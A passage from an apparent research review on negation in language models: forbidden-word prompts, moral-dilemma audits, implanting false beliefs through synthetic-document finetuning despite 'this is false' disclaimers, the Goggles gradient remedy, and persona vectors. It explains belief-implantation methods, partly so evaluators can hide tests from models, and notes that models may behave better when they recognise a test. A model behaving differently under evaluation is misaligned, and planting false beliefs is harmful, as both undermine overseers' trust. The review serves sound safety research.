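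Their 5,000 prompts each name a topic, forbid a word ("Do not mention the Eiffel"), and continue with up to 1,024 tokens of filler. The filler is text related to the topic, grammatical text with little content, or repetition of what came before. At the end, Mann and colleagues read off the probability of the forbidden word in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. They define rebound, in bits, as

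log₂ p(word after this filler) − average log₂ p(word after the longest fillers).

If the word has a probability of 1/64 straight after the instruction and 1/1,024 after the longest fillers, the rebound is 4 bits.

Rebound appeared immediately after the prohibition. It was strongest with related filler, weaker with near-empty text, and weakest with repetition. According to the abstract, it also intensifies with longer filler. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, which makes the average rebound at the longest fillers zero.

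This measure cannot show that the "not" backfires, because both terms come from prompts that contain the prohibition. A word that has just come up is usually more probable than one that came up a thousand tokens ago, so "Be sure to mention the Eiffel" would probably produce rebound as well. Mann and colleagues define a second score that uses a neutral prompt for comparison, but that prompt leaves out the whole instruction, including the word. To isolate the effect of the "not", they would need a prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it.

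Rebound varied widely between models, and size alone didn't explain the differences. Most of the small models showed only a brief rebound, but Bloom, with 560 million weights, showed it with every kind of filler. In OPT-2.7B, the rebound was large and persistent. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models, showed little rebound or even the reverse. Mann and colleagues also measured how sharply each model distinguishes neutral from negative statements about the same thing, and found that models with sharper distinctions tended to have longer-lasting rebound. The correlation was 0.44, which nine models are too few to establish.

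Mann and colleagues measured the probability of one word at one position, without having the models write a reply. A word that starts at one in a million will still almost never appear after becoming 16 times as probable. Rana's violation rates are better evidence about compliance because they come from words the model produced. Some of the nine models, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, had no training in following instructions, so they treat "Do not mention" as more text to continue.

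### Judgements about forbidden actions

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites an audit in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. Both figures appear in the audit, but they measure something narrower than this description suggests.

In the audit reported in *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model had to agree or disagree with one of four proposals about what he should do. Agreeing with "He should rob the store" counted as endorsing the robbery, and so did disagreeing with "He should not rob the store". The table uses the robbery as its example,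 but the figures are the share of answers that counted as endorsement across all 14 dilemmas.

| Proposal | Four Chinese models | Eight US commercial models | Four small open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store | 37% | 25% | 24% |
| He should not rob the store | 21% | 34% | 77% |
| He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store | 39% | 32% | 31% |
| He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store | 44% | 57% | 100% |

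The four open models have only 1 to 4 billion weights. A model that always replied "disagree" would score 0% in the first row and 100% in the second. The open models came fairly close to always disagreeing, agreeing with 24% of the plain proposals and 23% of the negated ones. If they had been consistent, they would have agreed with 76% of the negated ones. The small models clearly failed to adjust to the "not", but rejecting both proposals doesn't mean they supported the robbery.

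The models may also have tended to disagree for reasons that have little to do with negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that most of its 29 models tended to favor one answer. Qwen3 0.6B, for example, answered "Yes" to nearly everything, including questions without negation.

Elkins and Chun checked their measure in a revised version of the paper. Two people labelled 198 of the replies by reading the model's reasoning as well as its decision. Of the 102 replies that the original method had counted as endorsement, 39 did not endorse the action, and in 25 of those the model reasoned against it. The error was worst for the small open models. Across all models, the corrected rate of endorsement fell from 34% for the plain proposal to 26% for its negation. It was 42% for the compound negation in the table's last row, but that wording changes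 more than the polarity of the sentence.

The format probably caused some of these errors. The model had to give its decision before its reasoning, and no one had told it what agreement meant, so it could write "disagree" to mean that it disagreed with the robbery. This might explain why the US commercial models seemed to endorse the robbery in 98% of replies to "should not rob the store" but in 0% of replies to the compound negation.

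Reasoning before answering seems to help. For each model, Elkins and Chun measured the gap between its highest and lowest endorsement rates across the four wordings. The gap was 0.47 for Grok 4.1 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better, at 0.18, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.71, close to those of the small open models.

In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, a companion audit of 23 models, Elkins and Chun (2026) explicitly asked each model whether it agreed with the decision and told it to think first. When the proposal was negated, some models still counted as endorsing the action in 80% to 97% of replies. However, this audit scored agreement in the same way. OLMo 3 7B got the worst possible score in all seven subject areas, but a model that always answered "disagree" would get the same score.

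Even without the scoring problem, neither audit tests whether a model obeys a prohibition. In both, the model gives an opinion on what a repairman should do, and nobody forbids the model itself from doing anything. The revised paper describes its results as "unstable judgment, not disobeyed commands". A test of forbidden actions would give the model a task and the means to break a rule, then record whether it did.

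### Saying what to do instead

Prompt-writing guides often recommend replacing "Do not do X" with an instruction to do something else. One reason is that a prohibition has to name what it forbids, and merely mentioning a word can make a model produce it, as Kassner and Schütze found with BERT. Rana also recommends this and suggests replacing "Do not say Paris" with "Use only general geographic terms", but did not test any alternative wording.

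His figures put an upper bound on how much a developer could gain by not naming the word. Priming occurred in 170 of the 624 failures. If a new wording prevented all 170 and changed nothing else, the share of prompts that fail would drop from 25% to 18%. The gain could be smaller, because the named prohibition also suppressed the word on many prompts, and a vaguer instruction might not.

Another option is to move the negation into a prefix, as in "unkind" for "not kind", which linguists call *affixal negation*. The best evidence for this comes from yes/no questions in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time on questions that began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but only 17.5% of the time with "not correct" or "not valid". The gap was almost as large for Claude Opus 4.7, and 25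 of the 29 models did better with the prefix.

This advantage probably doesn't carry over to instructions such as "Do not be unkind", which can't be read as requests for confirmation. English speakers often use "Is it not correct that...?" to ask for confirmation, and a model that reads the question that way will answer "Yes". Sonnet's share of "Yes" answers rose from 23.5% with the prefix to 84.5% with "not".

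Other studies suggest that prefixes are harder for models. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) tested whether models could tell if a word contains an affixal negation. The models did much worse on words that contain one than on words that don't, and they confused negation with negative sentiment. For example, "fearless" contains a negation but is a compliment. Including explanations and examples in the prompt helped GPT-4 and Llama 2 considerably.

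Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, trained small models to predict whether the next sentence of a Wikipedia article would contain a negation. They compared training on affixal negations such as "unhappy", on single words such as "not", and on phrases such as "no longer". Affixal negations helped most on their largest reading test, where RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, rose from 54.1% to 68.0%. But RoBERTa also reached 63.9% after the same amount of ordinary sentence-prediction training without negations, so most of the gain may not come from learning about negation. The largest model, Llama 3.2 3B, improved by less than one point. Before the extra training, RoBERTa and Llama 3.2 3B were both four to six points less accurate on questions with affixal negations than on those with single-word ones.

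The tests measure whether a model understands a text or classifies a word correctly, not how a prompt changes its behaviour. They therefore don't show whether "Be unsparing" works better or worse than "Do not be lenient" in a system prompt.

A developer can also keep the negation and add text to help the model process it. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, proposed two kinds of prompt for this, one based on a warning and the other on a persona. Compared with the best existing prompts, these raised overall accuracy on negation questions by up to 3.17%, and accuracy on questions with negated distractors by up to 25.14%. However, performance was unstable when they reordered the prompts without changing the meaning. They used the persona to improve reasoning about negation, so the results do not show whether a negation can remove a persona's traits.

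Barreto and Jana found that, within a family of models, accuracy correlated more closely with attention to negation words than with model size. Rana found that attention did not predict whether a model would comply, but he compared prompts within a single model. Models that attend more to "not" could be better at negation in general, even if attention doesn't predict whether a model will comply with a given prompt.

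### What changes when the instruction forbids a trait

For a trait, the counterpart of semantic pressure is how often a model shows the trait when nothing forbids it, which a researcher could estimate by sampling replies and rating them. If Rana's pattern held for traits too, "Do not flatter the user" would fail most often in the models and situations where flattery is already most likely. That seems plausible, but Rana's model has no correct answer left once a word is forbidden, while a model told not to flatter a user about a poem can still say many true things about it.

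Priming may also work differently when an instruction bans a trait rather than a word. "Do not say Paris" contains the word that would break the rule. But sycophantic replies almost never use the word "sycophantic", so even if "Do not be sycophantic" makes that word more probable, it need not make flattery more probable. The risk seems greater with "Do not call the poem a masterpiece", which contains a phrase the model could repeat. A program can detect "masterpiece" in the reply and request another, as Rana recommends for critical uses, but it can't detect flattery by searching for a word.

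Replacing a prohibition with a positive instruction usually changes more than the negation. For example, replacing "Do not flatter" with "Name the weakest stanza first" removes the "not" but also specifies an act, and either change could explain an improvement. An experiment could separate the two by comparing replies to "Do not flatter", "Be candid", "Name the weakest stanza first", and "Do not flatter. Name the weakest stanza first". It would also need replies to "Flatter the user" and replies with no instruction, to test whether the "not" has any effect. None of the studies above included this comparison.

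The raters would also have to check for overcorrection, since "Be critical" may replace flattery with harshness. Using a language model as the rater could hide this. When Elkins and Chun had GPT-4o mini label the replies in their study, it matched the human labels 81% of the time but never used the categories for abstaining. A model rating for flattery might similarly label every reply as either flattering or harsh, even though the best reply to a mediocre poem is often neither.

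## What models learn from text labelled false

A prohibition in a prompt applies only to that conversation, but a label in the training data, such as "The following is false", could have a lasting effect. Researchers who were trying to make models treat false claims as true ran early tests of such labels.

### How finetuning implants a belief

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so an evaluator might want it to believe that it is in ordinary use. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of implanting a false belief in *Believe It or Not*: a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit to the weights that store a fact, and synthetic document finetuning. They tested 24 false facts, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and grouped them by plausibility. The most plausible were events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing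 its application to join the BRICS group. The least plausible, which they call *egregious*, included the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The groups in between were false accounts of events covered by the training data, and technical claims that merely sound right, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane.

For the finetuning, Slocum and colleagues began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. A language model listed kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then wrote and revised individual examples. They mixed the resulting 40,000 documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Belief usually appeared with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Documents that stated the fact directly and consistently implanted the belief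 better, but how realistic they were hardly mattered.

"Belief" in this work means that a model answers and acts as if the fact were true. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes two basic measures. In one, the model answers an open question, and another language model judges whether the answer fits the false fact or the true one. In the other, the model chooses between the two facts in a multiple-choice question. Slocum and colleagues added harder tests. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven or estimates what bakeries spend on maintenance. It should keep the belief when a prompt warns that it has just been finetuned on something false, and when a second model argues against the belief for four turns.

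Finetuned models passed most of these tests. Prompted models used the false facts in their work but often gave them up under pressure, and directly edited models did badly throughout. Even finetuning was less reliable for egregiously false claims. The model trained on the gravity claim used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether a model "believes" something can therefore depend on what it is asked to do.

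Slocum and colleagues also looked for belief in the activations, using a probe trained to separate true from false statements on general knowledge. For all but the most egregious implanted facts, the probe mostly classed the false version as true and the true version as false. It did the same for prompted models, even though their beliefs collapsed when challenged, so this result alone is weak evidence of belief. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, they searched for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. They found one that worked for most facts but failed on all the events after the end of the training data and on three of the five earlier events. By this measure, the model represented those falsehoods the same way as true statements.

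### Adding a disclaimer

If future models could recognise documents like these as false, the method might stop working. To simulate this, Slocum and colleagues put a disclaimer at the top of every training document. The short version described the text as "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer one also summarised the invented world and identified which parts were false. Both disclaimers weakened belief in egregious facts but had little effect on belief in more plausible ones. A more conspicuous notice, which announced a fake document from "Makebelievistan", was no more effective. When they trained models on chats instead of documents, notices in the user's question or the assistant's reply again weakened only the egregious beliefs.

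When Slocum and colleagues asked the models in a prompt whether documents with these disclaimers were trustworthy, the models easily identified them as false. However, the disclaimers had little effect on what the models learned from the same text in training.

Disclaimers may have had a modest effect on belief in every kind of fact, but one that was visible only for egregious claims because those beliefs were easiest to weaken. Egregious beliefs were fragile in other ways too. Belief in one of them fell from 80% to 50% on open questions when the same amount of training used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000. The more plausible beliefs were already strong on the basic questions after 10,000 documents, so with 40,000, a disclaimer could have made the training a good deal less effective without changing those scores much. We therefore can't conclude from these results that a model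 applies a disclaimer only when it has its own reasons to doubt the claim.

Slocum and colleagues did prevent the belief from forming when they trained the model on chats whose system prompt set out the false account, called it false, and told the model to pretend it was true. Once the system prompt was removed after training, the model did not believe the claims. They suggest that training changed a part of the model that handles role-play without changing its ordinary, truthful character. The same kind of instruction at the top of documents stopped egregious beliefs and weakened others on one test, but did not prevent false beliefs from forming in general.

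The result does not establish their explanation. A chat model given the false account and told to pretend will already produce most of the answers in the training data. Its prediction errors are then small, so training may have changed the weights less, whichever part of the model was involved. This would also fit the difference between chats and documents, because these models have had far more training in obeying a system prompt than a preamble to an article. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring how much the weights changed, or checking whether the model repeats the false claims when asked to role-play.

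### Absurd claims and stronger warnings

Negation neglect got its name from a May 2026 experiment that used six obviously false claims. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) credits the experiment to Mayne and colleagues, and CDR.cz reports the main figures. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics in 9.79 seconds. Another was that Queen Elizabeth II took up programming during a Covid lockdown and later wrote a university textbook on Python. There were roughly 10,000 synthetic documents for each claim, such as articles and Reddit posts.

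Before training, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B accepted the claims 2.5% of the time on average. After finetuning on documents without warnings, it accepted them 92.4% of the time. When the documents included explicit warnings, the average was still 88.6%. CDR.cz gives the first two figures for Qwen alone and the third for "models", which may include Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1. If the figures are comparable, the warnings reduced acceptance by less than 4 percentage points. Repeating the warnings did not help, and neither did presenting the texts as fiction or as the work of an unreliable source.

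The models also drew conclusions from the false claims. When asked who would win a 100-metre race against Sheeran in 2024, a finetuned model answered that Sheeran would win by a wide margin. Corrections that gave the true fact, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, lowered average belief much more than warnings did, to 39.9%, but this was still far above 2.5%. Belief fell sharply only when the denial was in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win".

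The measure could have detected a substantial effect from the warnings, even though 92.4% and 88.6% are both near the top of the scale. The figure fell by more than 50 points when the documents contained corrections, so warnings even half as effective would have produced a visible drop.

### The same failure in a smaller model

Penman, an independent researcher, repeated the comparison in July 2026 on the much smaller Qwen3-8B and proposed a remedy. Two long training runs used documents from the earlier experiment, one on Sheeran's victory and the other on an invented dentist in Portland, Oregon. Each run lasted 656 steps (adjustments of the weights) and used about 10,000 documents on the claim and as much ordinary text. Penman also ran short finetunings of 20 steps, each on a paragraph and five paraphrases of it. Of these, 24 were about invented novelists and 50 were about invented things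 from 50 different fields.

After training, the model answered questions with no document or label in its prompt. A second model classed each answer as *resisted* if it was coherent and treated the invented content as false, and as *absorbed* if it presented the content as true. An answer that invented opening hours for the dentist's practice counted as absorbed, even if it never stated that the dentist exists. The table gives the share of resisted answers, with the remedies in the last three rows.

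| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without labels | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents labelled false | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| In-context distillation | 95% | 100% | – | – |
| Goggles, "fictional" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, "planted by Redwood" | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

Labels at the beginning and end of every document made no consistent difference. On the dentist, they seem to have made things worse, but the result without labels varied widely between runs (30%, give or take 20 points), so this may mean little. In the two long runs without Goggles, the model started neutral and moved towards belief during training. The short runs suggest that the failure doesn't require tens of thousands of documents, though Penman used a learning rate ten times higher for them, so each step changed the weights more.

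### Putting the label in the gradient

Penman's remedy, called *Goggles*, removes the label from the documents and builds its effect into the training procedure. In ordinary finetuning, the *loss* measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The *gradient* of the loss gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. An optimiser then uses the gradient to adjust the weights to lower the loss. Goggles are small neural networks that change the gradient before it reaches the optimiser.

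Penman did not finetune all of Qwen's weights. The runs used LoRA, a common technique that leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two small matrices, A and B, beside it. For an input x, the layer then computes

h = W₀x + BAx.

At step k, the Goggles read three things for each token of the document: the input to this layer, the gradient arriving at its output, and what the LoRA matrices already contribute. From these, they compute a correction r_k. With φ for the trainable matrices A and B, and g_k for the ordinary gradient, the update is

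φ_k = Optimiser(φ_{k−1}, g_k + r_k).

After training, the Goggles come off. What remains is an ordinary finetuned model that should treat the content of those documents as fictional.

Finding corrections that have this effect is difficult, so Penman used two nested training loops. The *inner loop* is an ordinary finetuning run on documents about an invented subject, except that the gradients pass through the Goggles. The *outer loop* tests the resulting model and adjusts the Goggles to improve the next inner run.

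The outer loop compares the finetuned model with a *teacher*, another copy of Qwen3-8B. The teacher's prompt contains a passage from the documents, a statement that the passage is fictional, the corresponding real fact, a question, and instructions to answer as if from memory. In one example, the teacher answers that "Crysolene-7" is a fictional polymer and that the researcher and institute credited with it are fictional too. The model being trained, the *student*, gets only the question. The teacher can do the task because models handle labels well when the labels are in the prompt, and the outer loop uses that ability to teach the student what to learn from a document without a label.

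The gap between student and teacher is a *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. At each position in the teacher's reply, with p for the student's probabilities and q for the teacher's, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_t p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)],

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens t. Suppose that after "Crysolene-7 is a", the teacher gives "fictional" a probability of 0.9 and "strong" 0.1, while the student has these the other way round. The divergence is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76. It would be 0 if the student matched the teacher.

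A module that lowered only this number might teach the student to call everything fictional. Penman therefore added a second set of questions about unrelated matters, on which the student has to match the original Qwen. The full objective for the Goggles' own weights ψ is

L(ψ) = Σ_s [KL_claim(φ_s) + λ KL_locality(φ_s)],

with λ set to 1. KL_claim is the average divergence on questions about the invented content, KL_locality is the average on unrelated questions, and s marks the points in the inner run at which the procedure takes the measurement.

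To adjust ψ, the outer loop must calculate how a change in the corrections would have changed the student many steps later. Storing all the computations of a long inner run takes too much memory, so Penman let the inner run advance 20 steps, then replayed two stretches of three steps each and traced the effects through those alone. Penman started with short inner runs and lengthened them to at most 300 steps, because the procedure broke down when they were long from the start. Training one set of Goggles took about 12 hours on 16 H100 processors. The training data were about 40,000 generated documents on 4,000 subjects and four of the six claims from the May experiment. The Goggles had not processed the other two claims, about Sheeran and the dentist, before the test.

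### What the Goggles achieved

Resistance rose to between 76% and 94% with the generic "fictional" version. Penman's averages for the long runs differ slightly between the text and the table. The finetuned models scored about the same as the original Qwen on a test of truthfulness and another of expert science questions. There was also hardly any drift on true facts related to the invented ones.

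Resistance alone doesn't show that the student learned the documents' content together with its status. An answer counts as resisted whenever it treats the claim as false, and a model that had learned nothing about Sheeran's running career might well do that. Penman gives no baseline resistance rate for the untrained model. The second version of the Goggles provides better evidence. Its teacher attributed the documents to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had supposedly planted them to test whether a model would absorb false claims. On the dentist, 79% of the resisting answers named this source, and no answer to a neutral question did. An untrained model could not have produced that attribution. For Sheeran, where some questions didn't mention the claim, 10% of the resisting answers named the source.

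A drawback is that the Goggles can apparently attach a false origin to a text as easily as a true description, since nothing in Penman's account suggests that Redwood had anything to do with these documents.

Penman also claims that the effect persists under further finetuning that pushes the model back towards the claim. In the long runs, resistance rose early and remained high over all 656 steps, more than twice the length of the longest inner run used to train the Goggles. But the Goggles were active on every document about the claim throughout these runs. Penman describes no run that removes them and continues training on the same documents, which a developer would also want to see. Even with the Goggles active, resistance in the long runs was not guaranteed. A version trained only on 20-step inner runs resisted in just 32% of answers on Sheeran, and the finetuned model's score on the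 truthfulness test fell from 70% to 12%.

The weight changes in models trained through Goggles were unusually concentrated. The strongest direction in each LoRA update was on average about 12 times as strong as in an ordinary run and accounted for about 99% of the update's total energy (the sum of the squared strengths of all its directions). An update with a single direction has the form uvᵀ, so for an input x it adds u(vᵀx), a fixed vector scaled by the projection of x on v. This is the same as the steering formula, except that the coefficient depends on the input. Penman doesn't make this comparison, and a model contains many such updates, but it suggests that "treat this as fictional" may be a fairly simple addition to what the model learns. Resistance did not fall when Penman capped the strength of the updates near the ordinary level.

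In-context distillation, a simpler remedy, did as well as the "fictional" Goggles on Sheeran and better on the dentist. It uses a similar teacher, but during the finetuning itself. While the student trains on the documents, it also learns to match the teacher's answers to questions about them. Every new subject needs its own questions and teacher answers, whereas Goggles need that work only once for each label and model. Penman estimated that the 74 subjects in the short runs would need about a thousand questions, and did not try the method on them.

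The evidence for Goggles so far comes from one author's experiments with one model of 8 billion weights, finetuned with LoRA. The margins of error in the long runs cover different orderings of the documents for a single trained set of Goggles, so they don't measure variation between sets. GPT-5.5 judged the long runs, but the original Qwen3-8B, which may be lenient or erratic, judged the short ones. Penman also reports that the label doesn't take effect if the learning rate is lower than the one used to train the Goggles. Yet the long runs worked at a tenth of that rate, perhaps because they had many more steps.

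Training a model to call some things fictional may also make it worse at telling what is real, though Penman did not test this directly. Sutradhar and Roger measured this effect for ordinary synthetic document finetuning. They had models complete "Is X real or fictional? It is" for 24 real entities and 24 fictional ones, and compared the average probability of "real" for the two groups. Models finetuned on a single false fact lost much of the original model's ability to separate the two, but their scores on general benchmarks did not fall, so normal scores don't rule out this kind of damage.

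### Why the label has so little effect

Penman reports two explanations from Mayne and colleagues and tentatively adds a third. The first is that finetuning is biased towards representing claims as true. Penman doesn't explain this bias, but the documents suggest a reason. They contain many details that follow from the central claim, such as Reddit arguments over the £4 million Sheeran supposedly spent on a training facility. A model that represents Sheeran's victory as real can predict these details as it would for any other athlete, while a model that represents it as fiction has to learn the same details and also that they are fictional.

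A model's existing knowledge can partly counteract this bias. Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability a model gave to the false option in a two-way choice before finetuning. This probability predicted how well finetuning would implant the false claim, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures.

The second explanation is that weights that keep the label exist but are unstable. A finetuned model could in principle store the details of Sheeran's victory along with the fact that someone made it up, and it would predict the training documents well, but further training would still move its weights away from this solution. In Penman's long runs, belief grew as training continued, which fits this explanation, but a steady bias from the start would produce the same curve. A better test would be to take a model that already treats the claim as fiction and finetune it in the ordinary way on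 the labelled documents. Penman gives few details but writes that the effects of earlier interventions wore off under such training, which supports the explanation.

Penman suggests that the label fails because it contributes too few of the tokens. Slocum and colleagues' short disclaimer is about 4% of a 500-token document, so most of the loss comes from the claim and its details. But other results fit this explanation poorly. Slocum and colleagues' longer disclaimer, which included a summary of the invented world, had no more effect on plausible facts than the short one, and repeated warnings failed in the May experiment. The one form of denial that worked well, "did not win", is also the shortest. Giving the label more of the tokens might only make the model better at writing disclaimers.

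The training objective itself points to another part of the answer. For a document that consists of a label L followed by tokens d₁ to d_n, the loss is

−log P(L) − Σ_i log P(d_i | L, d₁, …, d_{i−1}).

Every loss term for the document's content is conditioned on the label before it, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model answers without a label. A model that repeats the claim only in labelled text can have exactly the same loss as one that repeats it everywhere. The objective therefore does nothing to stop the belief from spreading, and the bias towards truth can determine whether it spreads. When the text instead says "Ed Sheeran did not win", the model learns to predict the denial itself.

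In-context distillation has a second term, missing from this loss, that compares answers to questions without a label. With that term, resistance rose from at most 30% to 95% or more. Corrections may work similarly, though less completely, because they give the model something true to predict about who won the race.

Slocum and colleagues' use of tags also fits this account. They put a short tag at the top of every synthetic document and left it out of the loss, so the model learned to predict the text after the tag but not the tag itself. The ordinary web pages had no tag. After this training, the model brought up the implanted fact much less often in conversations on other subjects, but still treated it as true when asked about it. Many of the untagged pages did not mention the fact, and none contradicted it, so the model learned from the tag when to raise the subject but not whether the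 claim was true.

### Learning which sources to trust

The failure of labels seems to conflict with older evidence that models learn to distinguish good sources from bad ones. In one experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023), two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, made conflicting claims about chatbots. The finetuning data also included chatbot descriptions with no source attached, which agreed with TechNews in a set share of cases, such as 75%, 90% or 100%. The models learned to give the more reliable source's answers. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, which Penman describes as showing that models learn without explicit instruction to weight information by how reliable its apparent source is.

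Slocum and colleagues looked for this effect in their own documents. Belief in the false facts did not change when they replaced the people and institutions with famous or invented ones, or removed them. Rewriting technical passages in everyday language weakened belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so credibility may not have been the reason.

These findings are compatible. In the TechNews experiment, the source of a claim helped the model predict other text because the unattributed descriptions usually matched one source and not the other. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, famous and unknown authorities all supported the same false fact, and no other text in the training set showed them to be wrong. Similarly, if every document about a claim includes the disclaimer "This is false" and nothing else in the data depends on whether the disclaimer is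 correct, it makes no difference to the model's predictions of unlabelled text, even though a reader would understand it.

If this is right, a label should start to affect what a model learns once the model has trained on many labelled claims, some marked true and others false, along with unlabelled text that agrees with the labels. Sutradhar and Roger wanted their model to believe whatever appeared in the tag, so they included true facts among the tagged documents to keep the tag from becoming a sign of falsehood. They don't report what happened without that precaution. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They marked definitions with random strings, some for reliable definitions and others for unreliable ones, and included questions and answers in the training data that agreed only with the reliable definitions. When finetuned further on new definitions, the model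 absorbed those marked reliable more readily than those marked unreliable. So a label can affect what a model learns in finetuning when other text in the data supports it. But these labels were random strings rather than sentences calling a claim false, and a model that absorbs a claim less readily has not necessarily learned that the claim is false.

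## How negation enters the making and reading of persona vectors

Making a persona vector involves no finetuning, so labels in training data play no part in it. But researchers need to compare replies that show the trait with replies that don't, and to get replies without the trait, they usually have to tell the model in some way not to have it.

### From a trait description to a vector

Many researchers follow a recipe from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. In this recipe, a language model uses a trait's name and a short description to write five pairs of opposed system prompts, a set of questions, and instructions for a judge. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied the recipe to 240 traits, using a template to prompt for 40 questions likely to bring out the trait without asking for it.

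One of the positive prompts for evil in *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) is "Your responses should demonstrate evil intentions, focusing on harming people and causing suffering." For base models, which continue a text instead of following instructions, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes a character called Alex. The evil Alex "operates with a chillingly clear intent: to cause harm", while the good Alex "is guided by a strong ethical compass" and gives advice that aims "to prevent any form of harm or suffering". Similarly, the prompt that *Steering at the Source* (2026) contrasts with evil includes "Avoid suggestions that could cause harm or suffering". So even prompts that mostly describe good conduct may name the harm they rule out.

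The model then answers each question under each prompt, and a second model scores the replies from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (trait strongly present). It also scores their coherence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) keeps replies to positive prompts if their trait score is at least 50 and replies to negative prompts if it is below 50. All replies must also have a coherence score of at least 50. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps only pairs in which both replies meet the trait requirement.

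Finally, the researchers run the prompts and replies through the model again and record the activations at each layer. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, average them first over the tokens of each reply and then over the replies in each set. If a(y) is the average activation over the tokens of reply y, the vector is

v = mean of a(y) over D₊ − mean of a(y) over D₋,

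where D₊ contains the remaining replies with the trait and D₋ those without it. The tokens of the prompt don't enter the average. Wu and Henriksson also computed versions from the average over the prompt's tokens and from its last token alone, but used the reply average in their experiments. They took the vector from a layer about halfway through the model.

How well such vectors work depends on the trait. Perin and colleagues found that adding a sycophancy vector raised the judge's sycophancy score from 3.6 to 63.9 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 4.4 to 90.5 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The evil vector raised the evil score from 0 to only 14.1 in Llama and 8.6 in Qwen. These were the highest scores the researchers could reach while keeping average coherence at 70 or more.

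Researchers can subtract a finished vector, add it during finetuning to keep a model from acquiring the trait (*preventative steering*), or use it to measure the trait without changing anything. The wording of the prompts matters most for measurement.

### What counts as not evil

A negative prompt can request the absence of a trait, as in "Do not be evil", or something like its opposite, as in "Be kind". The papers that use the recipe differ on which of these they request. Under the template in *The Assistant Axis*, the negative prompt should both avoid the trait and show the opposing behaviour. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) also requires both, but forbids the trait's exact name in either the positive or the negative prompt. This rules out "Do not be evil" but allows "Do not harm anyone".

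Other papers only require the negative examples to lack the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which covers 53 traits, defines its negative set as replies that do not express the trait. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes its negative prompts for sycophancy and hallucination as simply encouraging the model to be helpful. Those prompts contrast the trait with the model's ordinary behaviour, which may already be somewhat sycophantic.

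The opposite of a trait isn't always clear. Wu and Henriksson list "good" as the opposite of evil and "empathetic" as the opposite of apathetic. Yet when they steer a model away from evil and have it grade schoolwork, they call it an "empathetic" scorer. Someone else might have chosen "harmless" or "honest" as the opposite of evil, and each choice would subtract a different set of replies.

Contrasting a trait with its opposite may also bring in differences that have little to do with the trait. *The Assistant Axis* looked for the main directions along which its 240 trait vectors vary. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, and seven did in Llama 3.3 70B. The largest ran roughly from calm and conscientious traits to edgy and impulsive ones. If evil replies tend to be edgy and kind ones calm, a vector made from the two will include some of that difference,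 and a sarcastic but harmless reply could raise the reading for evil.

The judge's scale stops at 0, so it doesn't distinguish the absence of a trait from its opposite. A neutral reply about train times and an unusually warm one can both score 0 for evil. Perin and colleagues found that both of their unmodified models scored 0.00 on the evil questions, so a rule that keeps only negative replies scoring below 50 would exclude hardly any. For a trait this rare, the contents of the negative set depend almost entirely on the prompt.

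*AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes more generally that paired prompts used for steering often differ in length, syntax, answer format and word choice as well as in the target concept, and that the vector can pick up any of these differences. Subtracting one side from the other should isolate the concept if nothing else differs. Unlike "Be evil" and "Do not be evil", the prompts "Be evil" and "Be kind" don't share the word "evil", so the difference between them may include a difference in what they mention.

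### Reading a trait by projection

To use a persona vector as a monitor, a researcher projects an activation on it:

reading = (h · v) / ‖v‖,

where h · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖v‖ is the length of v. A larger reading should mean more of the trait. The activation can come from the last token of the prompt, which gives a forecast before the model has written anything, or from the reply itself.

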